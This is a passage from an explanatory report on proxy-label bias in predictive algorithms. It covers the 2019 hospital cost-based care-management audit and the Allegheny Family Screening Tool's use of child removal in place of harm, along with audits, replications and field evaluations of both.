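| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The models performed similarly on the usual measures. Each predicted the outcomes it had not been trained on reasonably well, and a developer could have justified choosing any of the three.

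The table also suggests that total cost was a poor label even for a hospital that cared only about savings, which are part of the programme's purpose and the best argument for that label. Care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care, so avoidable costs are a better guide to savings than total spending. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model account for less of the hospital's total spending than those selected by the total-cost model, but for almost as much of its avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%). The model trained on avoidable costs captures more of them than either of the others, and it selects about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

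### What the doctors changed

Doctors also had a say in enrolment, so they could have noticed sick patients with low scores. Enrolled patients accounted for 1.3% of the patient-years, and 19.2% of them were Black. In a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band, at the same rate as the doctors had, 18.3% of those enrolled were Black. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

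Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black. Ignoring the original score and ranking everyone by predicted conditions would have raised that to 29.2%. The patients actually enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, while the group chosen by ranking everyone by predicted conditions would have had 7.6%.

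These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on factors the simulations left out, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Still, the results give little support to the idea that human review will correct a bad label, at least when reviewers see cases in an order the label has already set.

### The manufacturer's own data

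The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer only after finishing their work. The company then repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

Together they tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, while keeping the company's sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Since nothing else had changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. It is weaker evidence of how well the new index tracks need, because the index included predictions of health and the test then counted chronic conditions, an overlap of the kind that *RISED* forbids.

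The company and the researchers planned to develop the index into a broader predictor of health, and the researchers worked on it unpaid. The paper does not report any new version reaching hospitals.

### One hospital and a count of diagnoses

The detailed findings come from one algorithm at one hospital. The national replication makes it unlikely that the hospital was unusual, but it used the same algorithm and included only commercially insured patients. Neither dataset includes people without insurance, whose spending is probably an even worse guide to their health. The audit also relies on the hospital's assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme.

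The measure of illness is a harder problem because the count of chronic conditions, like cost, depends on access to care. If Black patients' illnesses went unrecorded more often than White patients', the true gap at the cut-off was larger than one condition. Laboratory results are less open to this objection, though they exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test.

Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured how much disease is missing from diagnosis records. They used UK Biobank, a British research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with results in the diabetes range had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The share was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably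 not record one when the result is borderline. But even after a second abnormal result in primary care, most people with low kidney function or anaemia still had no diagnosis a year later.

In some cases, disadvantaged groups were more likely to have their illness recorded. Among participants with anaemia, 57% of those who were not White already had a record of it, compared with 36% of White participants. People in the most deprived areas also had a record more often than those in the least deprived. Britain's health service differs from America's, and Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population, so these figures can't be used to correct the 2019 results. But they do show that an auditor should not assume which group's illness a count of diagnoses will understate more.

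Relabelling with diagnoses can miss people whose illness was never recorded. Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test, some on recorded diagnoses and some on blood results. When the highest-scoring tenth were tested, the models trained on diagnoses found between 23% and 29% fewer people with disease-range results than the models trained on blood results, depending on the condition. For diabetes, the entire shortfall was among participants who were not White. In that group, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of unrecorded cases, compared with 89% for the model trained on blood results.

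The second model achieved this by selecting 74% of all non-White participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had a result in the diabetic range. Some of that 3% may not have had diabetes, because HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people with the same blood sugar. Blood tests are a more direct measure of the disease than diagnosis codes, but their relationship to it can also vary between groups.

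### Turning the audit into a routine

The 2019 paper had consequences outside research. New York State opened an investigation of a major health system over its use of the algorithm, according to *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*, from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. In November 2019, Mullainathan's research centre at Booth set up an initiative to help health care organizations examine their own algorithms. The centre later published the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a free guide written by Mullainathan, Obermeyer and four others. The guide gives steps for listing every algorithm an organization uses, screening each one for bias, retraining or suspending the biased ones, and creating a structure to prevent new cases.

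Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* gives the details. The list of algorithms should record each one's owner, the population it serves, its "ideal target" (the intended target) and its "actual target" (the proxy label). Comparing the two targets needs no statistics. For the hospital's algorithm, they would have been "future health needs" and "future costs". In the screening step, an analyst runs the two calibration checks. Comparing scores with the actual target by group can reveal unrepresentative training data, and comparing them with the ideal target by group can reveal a bad label. One named person, the "steward", is responsible for the results and takes advice from a diverse group inside and outside the organization.

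Neither check requires access to the model's workings, so a vendor can't refuse by claiming they are a trade secret. The second check does need data on the ideal target. Brookings describes it as no harder than drawing a graph or running a regression, which is fair for a hospital that can link its scores to diagnoses and laboratory results. An agency without such records can't run the second check.

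The team has reported bias in many other algorithms, nearly all of it due to proxies. According to Brookings, health care organizations sought the team's help with population health management, operational efficiency and patient engagement. Chicago Booth adds that the method has carried over to finance and criminal justice. These reports suggest that the problem is widespread, but they are much weaker evidence than the 2019 audit because they omit the scores, samples and error sizes for each case.

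Outside auditors may also have to work with limited data. In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits of two models, one for reoffending and one for health insurance coverage, with restricted access to data. Common privacy measures, such as sharing fewer records or anonymizing them, could greatly increase the error in comparisons between groups. In the 2019 figures, for example, the top 3% of about 100,000 patient-years is about 3,000, of which 17.7%, or about 530, were for Black patients. If the hospital had released a random tenth of its records, only about 53 patient-years for Black patients would have remained above the cut-off.

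An auditor with no good measure of need can still run a weaker test. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes checking whether a score predicts an acceptable outcome better than one it should not predict, after recalibrating the score to each. In a university admissions example, the test established this when the unacceptable outcome was gender, but not when it was race. A hospital could use high cost as the unacceptable outcome and a flare-up of chronic illness as the acceptable one. But the test averages over all patients, so it wouldn't show which of them a bad label moves down the list, and a failed test is inconclusive.

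*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) applies an audit framework retrospectively to the 2019 algorithm and concludes that checking calibration on linked claims and clinical data would have exposed the problem with the cost label before launch. But calibration checks test only the scores, and patients must enrol to get help. The paper adds that enrolment depends on whether staff can reach patients, speak their language and gain their trust. A hospital can observe this only once the programme is running, so the framework calls for regular reports on who has enrolled relative to need.

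### A test on 1,024 patients

A hospital choosing between labels may want to detect bias before it trains a model on all its data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for this called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and tries to reconstruct it. The method trains the network on growing samples of patients from one group who share a label, such as Black patients with high predicted costs, and tracks how fast the reconstruction error falls. From that curve it estimates how many samples the network needs to learn the patterns in these patients' data. The group's AEq value is the base-2 logarithm of that estimate.

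If high-cost Black patients and high-cost White patients have different AEq values, the label probably selects different kinds of people in the two groups. Gulamali and colleagues tested this on the 2019 case with a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the two groups' values differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many samples as the other. When they used chronic conditions instead, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AEquity thus led to the same choice of label as the full audit. Among low-risk patients, the values differed by race for all three labels, though least for chronic conditions.

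The result is encouraging for so small a sample, but the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. The method also does not measure need, so it can show that the selected Black and White patients differ but not which group is sicker. A sound label could fail the test if a disease takes different forms in the two groups. The test could also miss a bad label that selected equally unsuitable patients from both.

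A second example in the same paper makes the risk clearer. To predict deaths in a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues preferred five-year mortality to one-year mortality as the label because the AEq values of Black and White participants were closer. A programme that needs to find people in immediate danger could not choose five-year mortality for that reason. The paper acknowledges that AEquity needs a clearly identified gold-standard label and cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias. AEquity is more useful as a low-effort warning that a label needs the full calibration check.

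### Cost and hospital use as targets since 2019

It is uncertain how many care programmes still rank patients by cost, since the evidence consists of statements and individual examples. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms from the 2019 research "remain in use today". He added that many developers say their products predict "health risks" or "health needs" when they predict cost, and urged public insurance programmes to refuse to pay for products labelled this way. Obermeyer is well placed to know, having worked with regulators and state attorneys general, but he gave no count. He also co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms.

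Patel, Baum and Basu (2024), in *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, say that outreach to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically relies on models trained to predict high costs. Using records from 26 states and Washington DC, they found that a standard model was less likely to identify at-risk Black patients than at-risk White patients. Their best model reversed that gap and identified 11.3% of the patients who later made an avoidable emergency or hospital visit, compared with 3.4% for the standard model.

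Those two percentages come from models that predict the same outcome with different inputs and fitting methods, so a change of label can't explain the difference between them. The study comes partly from Waymark, a care management company with an interest in better targeting.

Researchers are still building models that predict cost. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) presents several for Norway, based on health surveys and national registries, and recommends using them to guide preventive care. They are well calibrated for cost in new data, as the American algorithm was. Spending may track need more closely in Norway's public health system than under American insurance, but only comparing spending with illness in each group could establish that.

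Other programmes rank by hospital use. *Implementation of a peer health navigator program* (2026) describes one in the Australian state of Victoria that selects patients by their predicted risk of three or more unplanned admissions in the next year. The algorithm runs only after a patient has had an unplanned admission, so someone equally ill who has stayed away from hospital gets no score.

A few designs start from illness. *Balancing fidelity and flexibility* (2026) describes an American tool that looks for people with at least two chronic conditions, social risk factors and certain patterns of care use. Its stated aim is to move from cost to overall need. Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026), in *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, rank people by a weighted sum of 38 chronic conditions. They tested the ranking against hospital admissions and high cost among 27,190 members of a health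 insurance plan.

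## Child welfare screening: predicted removal used in place of harm

A child protection agency has no measure of harm as direct as the blood tests a hospital can use to check its cost label. Maltreatment mostly happens in private, so the agency knows only what people report and what its own staff find. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), to help decide which reports to investigate. The AFST is meant to predict danger to a child, but its proxy label is the child's removal from home, which the agency and a court decide.

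Over-triage is more serious here than in a care programme. A patient who gets a nurse without needing one loses little, but an unnecessary investigation burdens a family and can end in separation.

### How a report becomes a score

The county uses the tool only for reports it can choose not to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, but it lets the county dismiss other reports, which mostly concern neglect. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a call screener takes the details of these other reports, checks them against official records and adds anyone else in the household. Software then looks these people up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from several public services, and produces a score from 1 to 20.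 The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) documents Version 2 of the model, which replaced the original at the end of 2018. Version 2 uses child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, as well as the allegations in the report. The developers reduced 451 variables to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that discards inputs that add little. The model estimates each child's probability of removal within two years. Each of the 20 scores covers about 5% of the children in the development data, with 20 the highest. In the test data, about 55% of children who scored 20 went into care within two years.

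The screener sees only the highest score of any child on the report. If that score is 18 or more and one of the children is under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. A supervisor can override this, and under Version 2 had to give a written reason. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that screeners using Version 1 already needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a removal score of 18 or more. They also describe a fault in that version that replaced some of the model's real input values with zeros, though most of the scores shown were still close to correct.

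A second default works in the opposite direction. In 2019 the software recommended dismissing a report if the highest score was 10 or less and every child was at least 12 years old. The county has since widened this rule to scores of up to 12 and children as young as 7. Supervisors can override this default too, but if they wrongly accept a recommendation to dismiss, the county may never find out.

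Once the county decides to investigate, the investigator and any later caseworkers do not see the score. This limits the risk that a high score will itself lead to removal. The score can still affect the label indirectly, because it influences whether the county investigates, and an investigation makes removal more likely.

### From re-referral to removal

Version 1 had two models. One predicted removal within two years, and the other predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years after the county screened out the first report. The screener saw the higher of the two scores.

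Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping re-referral. A high re-referral score could reflect repeated calls about the same issue, as when one parent in a custody dispute keeps reporting the other. Black children were also more over-represented at the initial report than at any other step in the process, so predicting further reports carried that imbalance into the score. Screeners considered cases with high re-referral scores less suitable for investigation. Finally, a comparison with hospital injuries suggested that the re-referral score added nothing to the removal score.

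These are good reasons, but the change introduced a problem of selective labels. The county can observe re-referral even for children whom nobody investigated. For the removal model, however, the developers used only the cases that the county had screened in, which were 45,801 of the 82,211 records. Version 2 therefore has no training outcomes for the other 44%.

Removal also depends on whether someone reports the family, a screener opens an investigation, an investigator finds the home unsafe, and a judge agrees. If the agency makes a dangerous home safe by other means, such as treatment for a parent's addiction, the record shows no removal and the model learns to treat similar families as low risk. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that a model trained on removals may predict how institutions respond to a family instead of the risk to the child.

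*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) reports the county's reasons for choosing removal despite this. Removal is a severe outcome, so predicting it may help to find the children in most danger. Because it is severe, it should also depend less on individual workers' habits than milder decisions do. This would protect the label from random differences between workers, but not from a tendency that most of them share.

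A Danish study shows how well an agency's past contact with a family can predict its later actions. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, built models to predict removal within four months of a report. The best had an AUC of 0.87. Another reached 0.82 with only seven inputs, six of which described earlier reports, services or removals. Families with long histories may well be more dangerous, but caseworkers may also be readier to remove a child from a family they already know, and the AUC doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

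The same study identifies a possible source of label bias unrelated to race. Danish authorities remove children mostly soon after birth or in their teens, although maltreatment is about as common at other ages. A model that predicts removal could therefore rank an eight-year-old below a teenager in equal danger. When Rosholm and colleagues adjusted for age, their main conclusions did not change. The Allegheny model also uses age as an input, so it would reproduce any such pattern in the county's removals.

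### Harm on the public page, removal in the technical reports

Allegheny County describes the score inconsistently. Its Department of Human Services' current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score "estimates the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". A page with the same title at an older county address says that a higher score means a greater chance of out-of-home placement. The 2024 research summary combines the two, referring to safety problems so serious that a judge will order removal.

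Version 2's own report makes clear that the training data record removals. Outside descriptions of the target also vary. *AI Mismatches* (2025) says that the system predicts the likelihood of foster care placement within two years, while *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of research data, says that risk models built on the county's data target future child harm, measured for example by re-referrals. The survey thus conflates harm, the intended target, with re-referral, a label that the county has since abandoned.

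The difference could affect a screener's decision when a caller describes a worrying incident but the family has a low score. A screener who thinks the score measures harm has a reason to discount the caller. If the screener knows that it predicts removal, they can see that the child may still need help but will probably stay at home. The county's public wording would be defensible if removal tracked harm closely for every kind of family, but the county would need to show that it does.

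### One score for a whole household

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation, audited the model using data obtained from the county. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* draws on de-identified records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and on three months of live data from early 2021. The county also supplied the weights of several versions of the model. Most of the analysis concerns a slightly updated Version 2. The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication, so the defences below come mostly from other documents.

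The audit found that the highest score in a household applies to the whole family. In its example, three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The five-year-old is the alleged victim and has a low score, but the 15-year-old's score puts the family under the high-risk protocol.

Taking the maximum makes high scores more common, because larger households have more chances to include a high-scoring child. By construction, about 15% of individual scores are 18 or above, but Vaithianathan and colleagues report that 24% of referrals met the high-risk criteria.

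When the ACLU applied the high-risk protocol to the test data, 33% of households with at least one Black member qualified, compared with 20% of other households. The two groups' individual scores looked similar except at the very bottom and top of the scale. Household size did not explain the difference, because Black households had higher scores on average than other households with the same number of children.

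The county had a policy of assessing every child on a report before it adopted the tool, and the county's documents describe the choice of which child to label the victim as "somewhat arbitrary". These are reasonable grounds for scoring all the children, but weaker grounds for showing screeners only the highest score, because a screener who saw scores of 5, 10 and 18 could ask why the oldest child's was so different.

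The ACLU also objects that the developers mostly tested individual scores against individual outcomes, although screeners act on one result per household. When the auditors tested the model in ways closer to its actual use, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences. Vaithianathan and colleagues published some results for whole referrals. Their chosen model flagged about a quarter of referrals as high-risk, and a child went into care within two years in slightly under half of those. The flagged referrals included just over half of all the referrals that led to a removal. The model therefore produces many false positives and many false negatives even when judged on removal, the outcome it was built to predict.

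### Records that a family cannot shed

The audit's other main criticism concerns the model's proxy inputs. Some record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, regardless of how long ago it was or how the case ended. A parent cannot remove such a record. In the 2010–2014 data, 65% of Black households had someone with a jail record, compared with 40% of other households. For juvenile probation, the shares were 27% and 9%.

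Behavioural health records raise a similar problem because they cover people who used public services, while someone who paid privately for the same treatment would probably not appear. Among people whose inputs were otherwise identical, the auditors found scores up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. A parent who seeks help through a public clinic can therefore be scored as riskier than one who gets no help.

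The ACLU retrained the model without these inputs to measure how much they improved its predictions. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737 without juvenile probation data, and by the same amount without the "ever in" variables. Removing all the disputed groups of inputs reduced the AUC by less than 0.01. Leaving out juvenile probation would have lowered the share of affected families labelled high-risk by more than 10%.

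The audit found that these inputs barely improved even the prediction of removal, which leaves little reason to keep them. The county wanted to base decisions on as much information as possible, and it says that screeners could not make sense of all the available records quickly enough. The developers can argue that screeners already had access to the same records before the tool existed and had to review them by hand, while a model at least weighs them the same way each time. But that consistency is useful only if the records help the screener judge danger to the child.

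Deleting the "ever in" variables would not remove the racial gap. Among households with at least five people on the report, the model recommended investigating 47.4% of those with a Black member and 30% of the others. Without the variables, the gap fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Most of the gap must come from other inputs, the label, real differences in risk, or some mixture.

The audit can't apportion it, because its measures of accuracy also use removal as the outcome. The ACLU acknowledges this problem and adds that the tool now influences which families the agency investigates, and so which children it removes. The auditors avoid saying whether the model is fair or accurate. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that the developers could have made different choices while barely reducing the model's performance on the developers' own measure.

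### The ethical review and the argument from accuracy

The county commissioned an ethical review before launching the tool. Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a child welfare scholar at Berkeley, concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. They argued that an agency would need to justify not using the most accurate method available. One member of the development team also worked at the University of Auckland, but this is not evidence that the review was biased.

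The argument is sound if accuracy means judging danger to children correctly, but the evidence for it relied heavily on the agency's own outcomes. The Department of Human Services reported that, before the tool, screeners dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If the model's scores defined high and low risk, as seems likely, these figures measure how often screeners disagreed with the model, and they are error rates only if the score is a good measure of danger.

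A comparison from California has the same limitation. The Department of Human Services cites research that compared a similar model with Structured Decision Making, a manual questionnaire that many American agencies use. Of the 7% of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9% later went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen with the questionnaire. Investigators also confirmed an allegation for 33.0% of the first group and 12.8% of the second. The model was clearly better at predicting what the agency would do. Unless agency decisions are almost unrelated to danger, it was probably also better at finding children in danger, but how much better is uncertain.

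The reported accuracy of Version 1 was also too high. The developers reported an AUC of about 0.77 to 0.78, but later found that they had split some siblings between the training and test data, which made the test too easy. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* still compares an AUC of 0.78 for the AFST with 0.62 for its own model, which predicts abuse and neglect from insurance claims. The two models differ in their data as well as their labels, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the AFST is better at finding maltreatment.

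Dare and Gambrill did consider matters other than accuracy, noting, for instance, that people in the county's databases may have no way to opt out. Pandey and Saxena (2026) criticize public consultation more broadly in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They read official and community documents on three public systems, including the AFST, and argue that records of consultation filter out demands such as not deploying a system at all. In Allegheny, they say, this filtering began with procurement and design, before any community engagement. The county does list community meetings as part of the tool's development, but it is harder to object effectively to predicting removals at a meeting held after an agency has decided to do so.

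### The hospital injury check

The developers' best answer to the objection that the model predicts removal rather than harm is a comparison with hospital records, which the model had not used. They matched children in the county's referral data with visits to UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. If the model predicted only the agency's behaviour, its scores should have had little connection with injuries.

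Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children after a high-risk referral with children after other referrals. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the high-risk group was more likely to have that type of hospital visit.

| Hospital visit after referral | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
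| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are evidence for the tool. Children it rates as high-risk are hurt more often, and the 95% confidence intervals for all children are well above 1. A model that only reproduced bureaucratic habits would be unlikely to give this result.

The score's link with abuse is weaker than its link with injuries in general, though, and the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. One explanation is that the tool screens reports of neglect, and a neglected child may get hurt in an accident that doctors don't attribute to abuse. Another is poverty, since poor families may live beside busier roads or in buildings with worse stairs, and may also be more likely to have a child removed. The score would then predict injuries even if it was only weakly related to how parents treat their children.

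The developers included cancer to rule out some of these alternatives. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so an association with the score would suggest that high-scoring children visit this hospital more. For all children, the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.95 to 1.61, which includes 1, and the developers concluded that the score identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. Their figures for children who are not Black don't support so strong a conclusion. In that group, the odds ratio for cancer is 1.68, slightly higher than for injuries from abuse, and its interval of 1.16 to 2.43 excludes 1. Childhood cancer is rare and this is one result among several, so it may be a fluke. But even if cancer had no association with the score, poverty could still explain the association with injuries, because hazards such as dangerous staircases injure children without causing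 cancer.

The differences by race are more relevant to the choice of label. In every row, the high-risk flag is more weakly associated with hospital visits among Black children. This could happen if the agency removed Black children at lower levels of danger, because their scores would then be less informative about harm. It could also happen if Black children outside the high-risk group were already more likely to be injured for other reasons. Odds ratios can't show which explanation is right. As in the 2019 hospital audit, the useful comparison is between Black and other children with the same score, in this case of their injury rates.

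The developers compared removals by race and found that, at the same score, children who were not Black were slightly less likely to go into care than Black children. They inferred that the model scored children who were not Black slightly too high. That follows if removal is the right standard. But if the county removes Black children on weaker grounds, the same figures could appear even when the model scores Black children too high relative to their risk of harm.

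Fatalities are less open to interpretation. Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at deaths and near-deaths that occurred more than 50 days after a referral and that the state's child protection law requires the county to review. Each additional point on the score was associated with an increase of about 0.074 per 1,000 in the chance of such an event. If that average applies across the whole scale, the chance is roughly 1.4 per 1,000 higher for a child who scores 20 than for one who scores 1. The association is statistically clear, but very few high-scoring children will die or nearly die.

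The same report compared models that differed in how accurately they predicted removal. An ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.64 for removal, while the LASSO model had 0.76. Their associations with fatalities were 0.061 and 0.074 per 1,000, respectively, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The LASSO model was therefore much better at predicting the proxy, but not detectably better at predicting deaths. With so few deaths, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it does not support the assumption that a higher AUC for removal means safer children.

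Injuries are also an incomplete measure of maltreatment. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse* reports that 70% of the children it studied had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. The tool mainly deals with neglect, and hunger, an unheated home or a parent who disappears for days may leave no injury for a hospital to code. Injuries are also coded as abuse only if someone suspects abuse. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* describes research in which Black patients were still somewhat more likely to be suspected cases after adjustment for socioeconomic and hospital factors (odds ratio 1.10). Counting all injuries avoids that judgement but includes more accidents.

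Evidence from elsewhere makes it less likely that Allegheny's result was specific to one hospital. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection algorithm, compared the algorithm's scores with state hospital records that its developers did not have. In the control group, children with higher scores were hospitalized more often for reasons that may indicate maltreatment, and this pattern was consistent across the main racial and socioeconomic groups.

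Another possible objection is that removal may itself cause later problems. To test this, Rosholm and colleagues looked separately at Danish children for whom the agency took no action within four months. Higher scores were still associated with more crime, illness and school absence, so removal can't explain the whole pattern. They call such correlations a necessary but not sufficient condition for a model to predict maltreatment. Much like the Allegheny injury check, these correlations justify treating a high score as a warning sign, but not calling it a probability of harm.

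### What a removal model misses

Allegheny's records also show whether the investigator found the allegation substantiated and whether the agency offered services to the family. Researchers can use these two outcomes to see which cases a removal label ranks too low. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues used records of 46,544 calls from before the tool's launch. They trained one model to predict removal and another to predict whether human screeners would open an investigation. Then, among the cases the county had investigated, they checked those that each model ranked highest.

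The removal model was better than the model of screeners' decisions at finding children who later went into care, but substantially worse at finding substantiated cases and families who were offered services. Screeners were evidently responding to something the removal label did not capture, even though the model had hundreds of variables about each family.

Both of these outcomes are agency decisions, so they don't prove that the screeners were right about danger, since an investigator may share the assumptions of the colleague who took the call. Still, the cases include families that an investigation could help without separating them. If screeners came to rely on the removal score, the agency might spend more time on cases likely to end in separation and less on children whom earlier help could protect at home.

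As a remedy, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues tried their method of using experts' decisions as the label wherever the experts seemed to agree. The resulting model found considerably more substantiated cases and more families who were offered services than the removal model did, and it predicted removal about as well. A simulation confirmed that the method copies a strong prejudice if every expert shares it. The Department of Human Services has suggested the simpler change of showing screeners several scores for different outcomes instead of one.

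## Field studies of child welfare scores: what changed when workers saw them

A removal score affects a family only if it changes a decision at the agency. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing decisions made with and without scores, first in Allegheny County and then in other places with similar tools. Most judge the results by the agency's own later actions, but a few use hospital records.

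### Allegheny before and after the launch

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) asked whether the AFST widened or narrowed differences in how the county treats Black and White families. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects.

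The researchers obtained county records from 2010 to 2020 but used only reports made before October 2019, so that the pandemic would not distort the follow-up. The main analysis covers 79,725 reports that screeners were free to dismiss. The researchers counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as White if it named a White child and no Black child. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the investigation rate for White reports after the August 2016 launch from the change for Black reports. If nothing else affected the two groups differently at that time, the result is the tool's effect on the gap in investigation rates.

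Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or about a third. Among reports that scored 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points from a starting gap of 9.2. The county investigated a larger share of these high-scoring reports than before, so the gap narrowed at least partly because more White families were investigated. Across all scores, the gap narrowed sharply in the launch year and then partly reopened, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

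Removals followed a similar pattern. The researchers could also use a control group for this outcome, the reports of abuse or severe neglect that the county must investigate whatever the score. An agency-wide effort to reduce racial gaps should have affected those reports too. Relative to this control group, the Black-White gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. The standard error is 0.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A before-and-after comparison without the control group gives a more precise estimate, a fall of 1.9 points, but an agency-wide change could explain that fall.

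The county has published larger estimates. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* puts the fall in the investigation gap for the highest-risk reports at 83%, compared with 65% in the 2026 paper. The county's figure of 73% for the fall in the removal gap covers only investigated reports.

Rittenhouse and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists several changes made alongside the tool. The county had required a home visit before deciding whether to investigate any household with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to 4. It also gave screeners a larger role in the decision. Reports about Black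 families tend to involve more young children, so the new age limit could have changed the racial gap by itself. The control group would not reveal this effect, because the home-visit rule matters only for reports that the county can dismiss. The tool is still the more likely cause, because the gap narrowed most at the scores where the high-risk protocol applies.

### Mistakes counted by later removals

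A county could close a racial gap by investigating families at random, so a narrower gap does not prove that decisions improved. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also counted mistakes. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all the reports that screeners could dismiss.

| Outcome counted as a mistake | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
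| Dismissed, but the county removed a child within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, but no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure improved. Dismissals that were followed by a child's removal from home fell by 22% for reports about White children and 11% for reports about Black children, though that is about three fewer per 1,000 reports in both groups. The researchers conclude that the tool probably reduced disparities and improved the welfare of both groups.

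But the first two rows use removal as the standard for a correct decision, and removal is also what the tool predicts. Screeners who follow an accurate removal score will therefore dismiss fewer families whose children the county later removes, whether or not those children were in danger. Suppose an agency removed children whenever a family's file ran to more than a hundred pages. A model could learn to recognize long files, and screeners who followed it would make fewer mistakes of both kinds by this standard, without making any child safer.

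The AFST is much better than that, because children with high scores also suffer more injuries. So some of the improvement is probably real, but these error rates can't show how much. They also leave out dismissed families whom nobody reported again, since a removal normally requires an investigation first.

In an endnote, Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes the county removes only children who were actually maltreated. They argue that the tool is unlikely to change how often removals are wrong, so a change in the error rates is still informative. This would hold if wrongful removals were spread evenly over families. But if they are more common among families with long public records, a tool that sends investigators to more of those families could raise the share of removals that are wrong, and the study would count each wrongful removal as a case of maltreatment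 caught.

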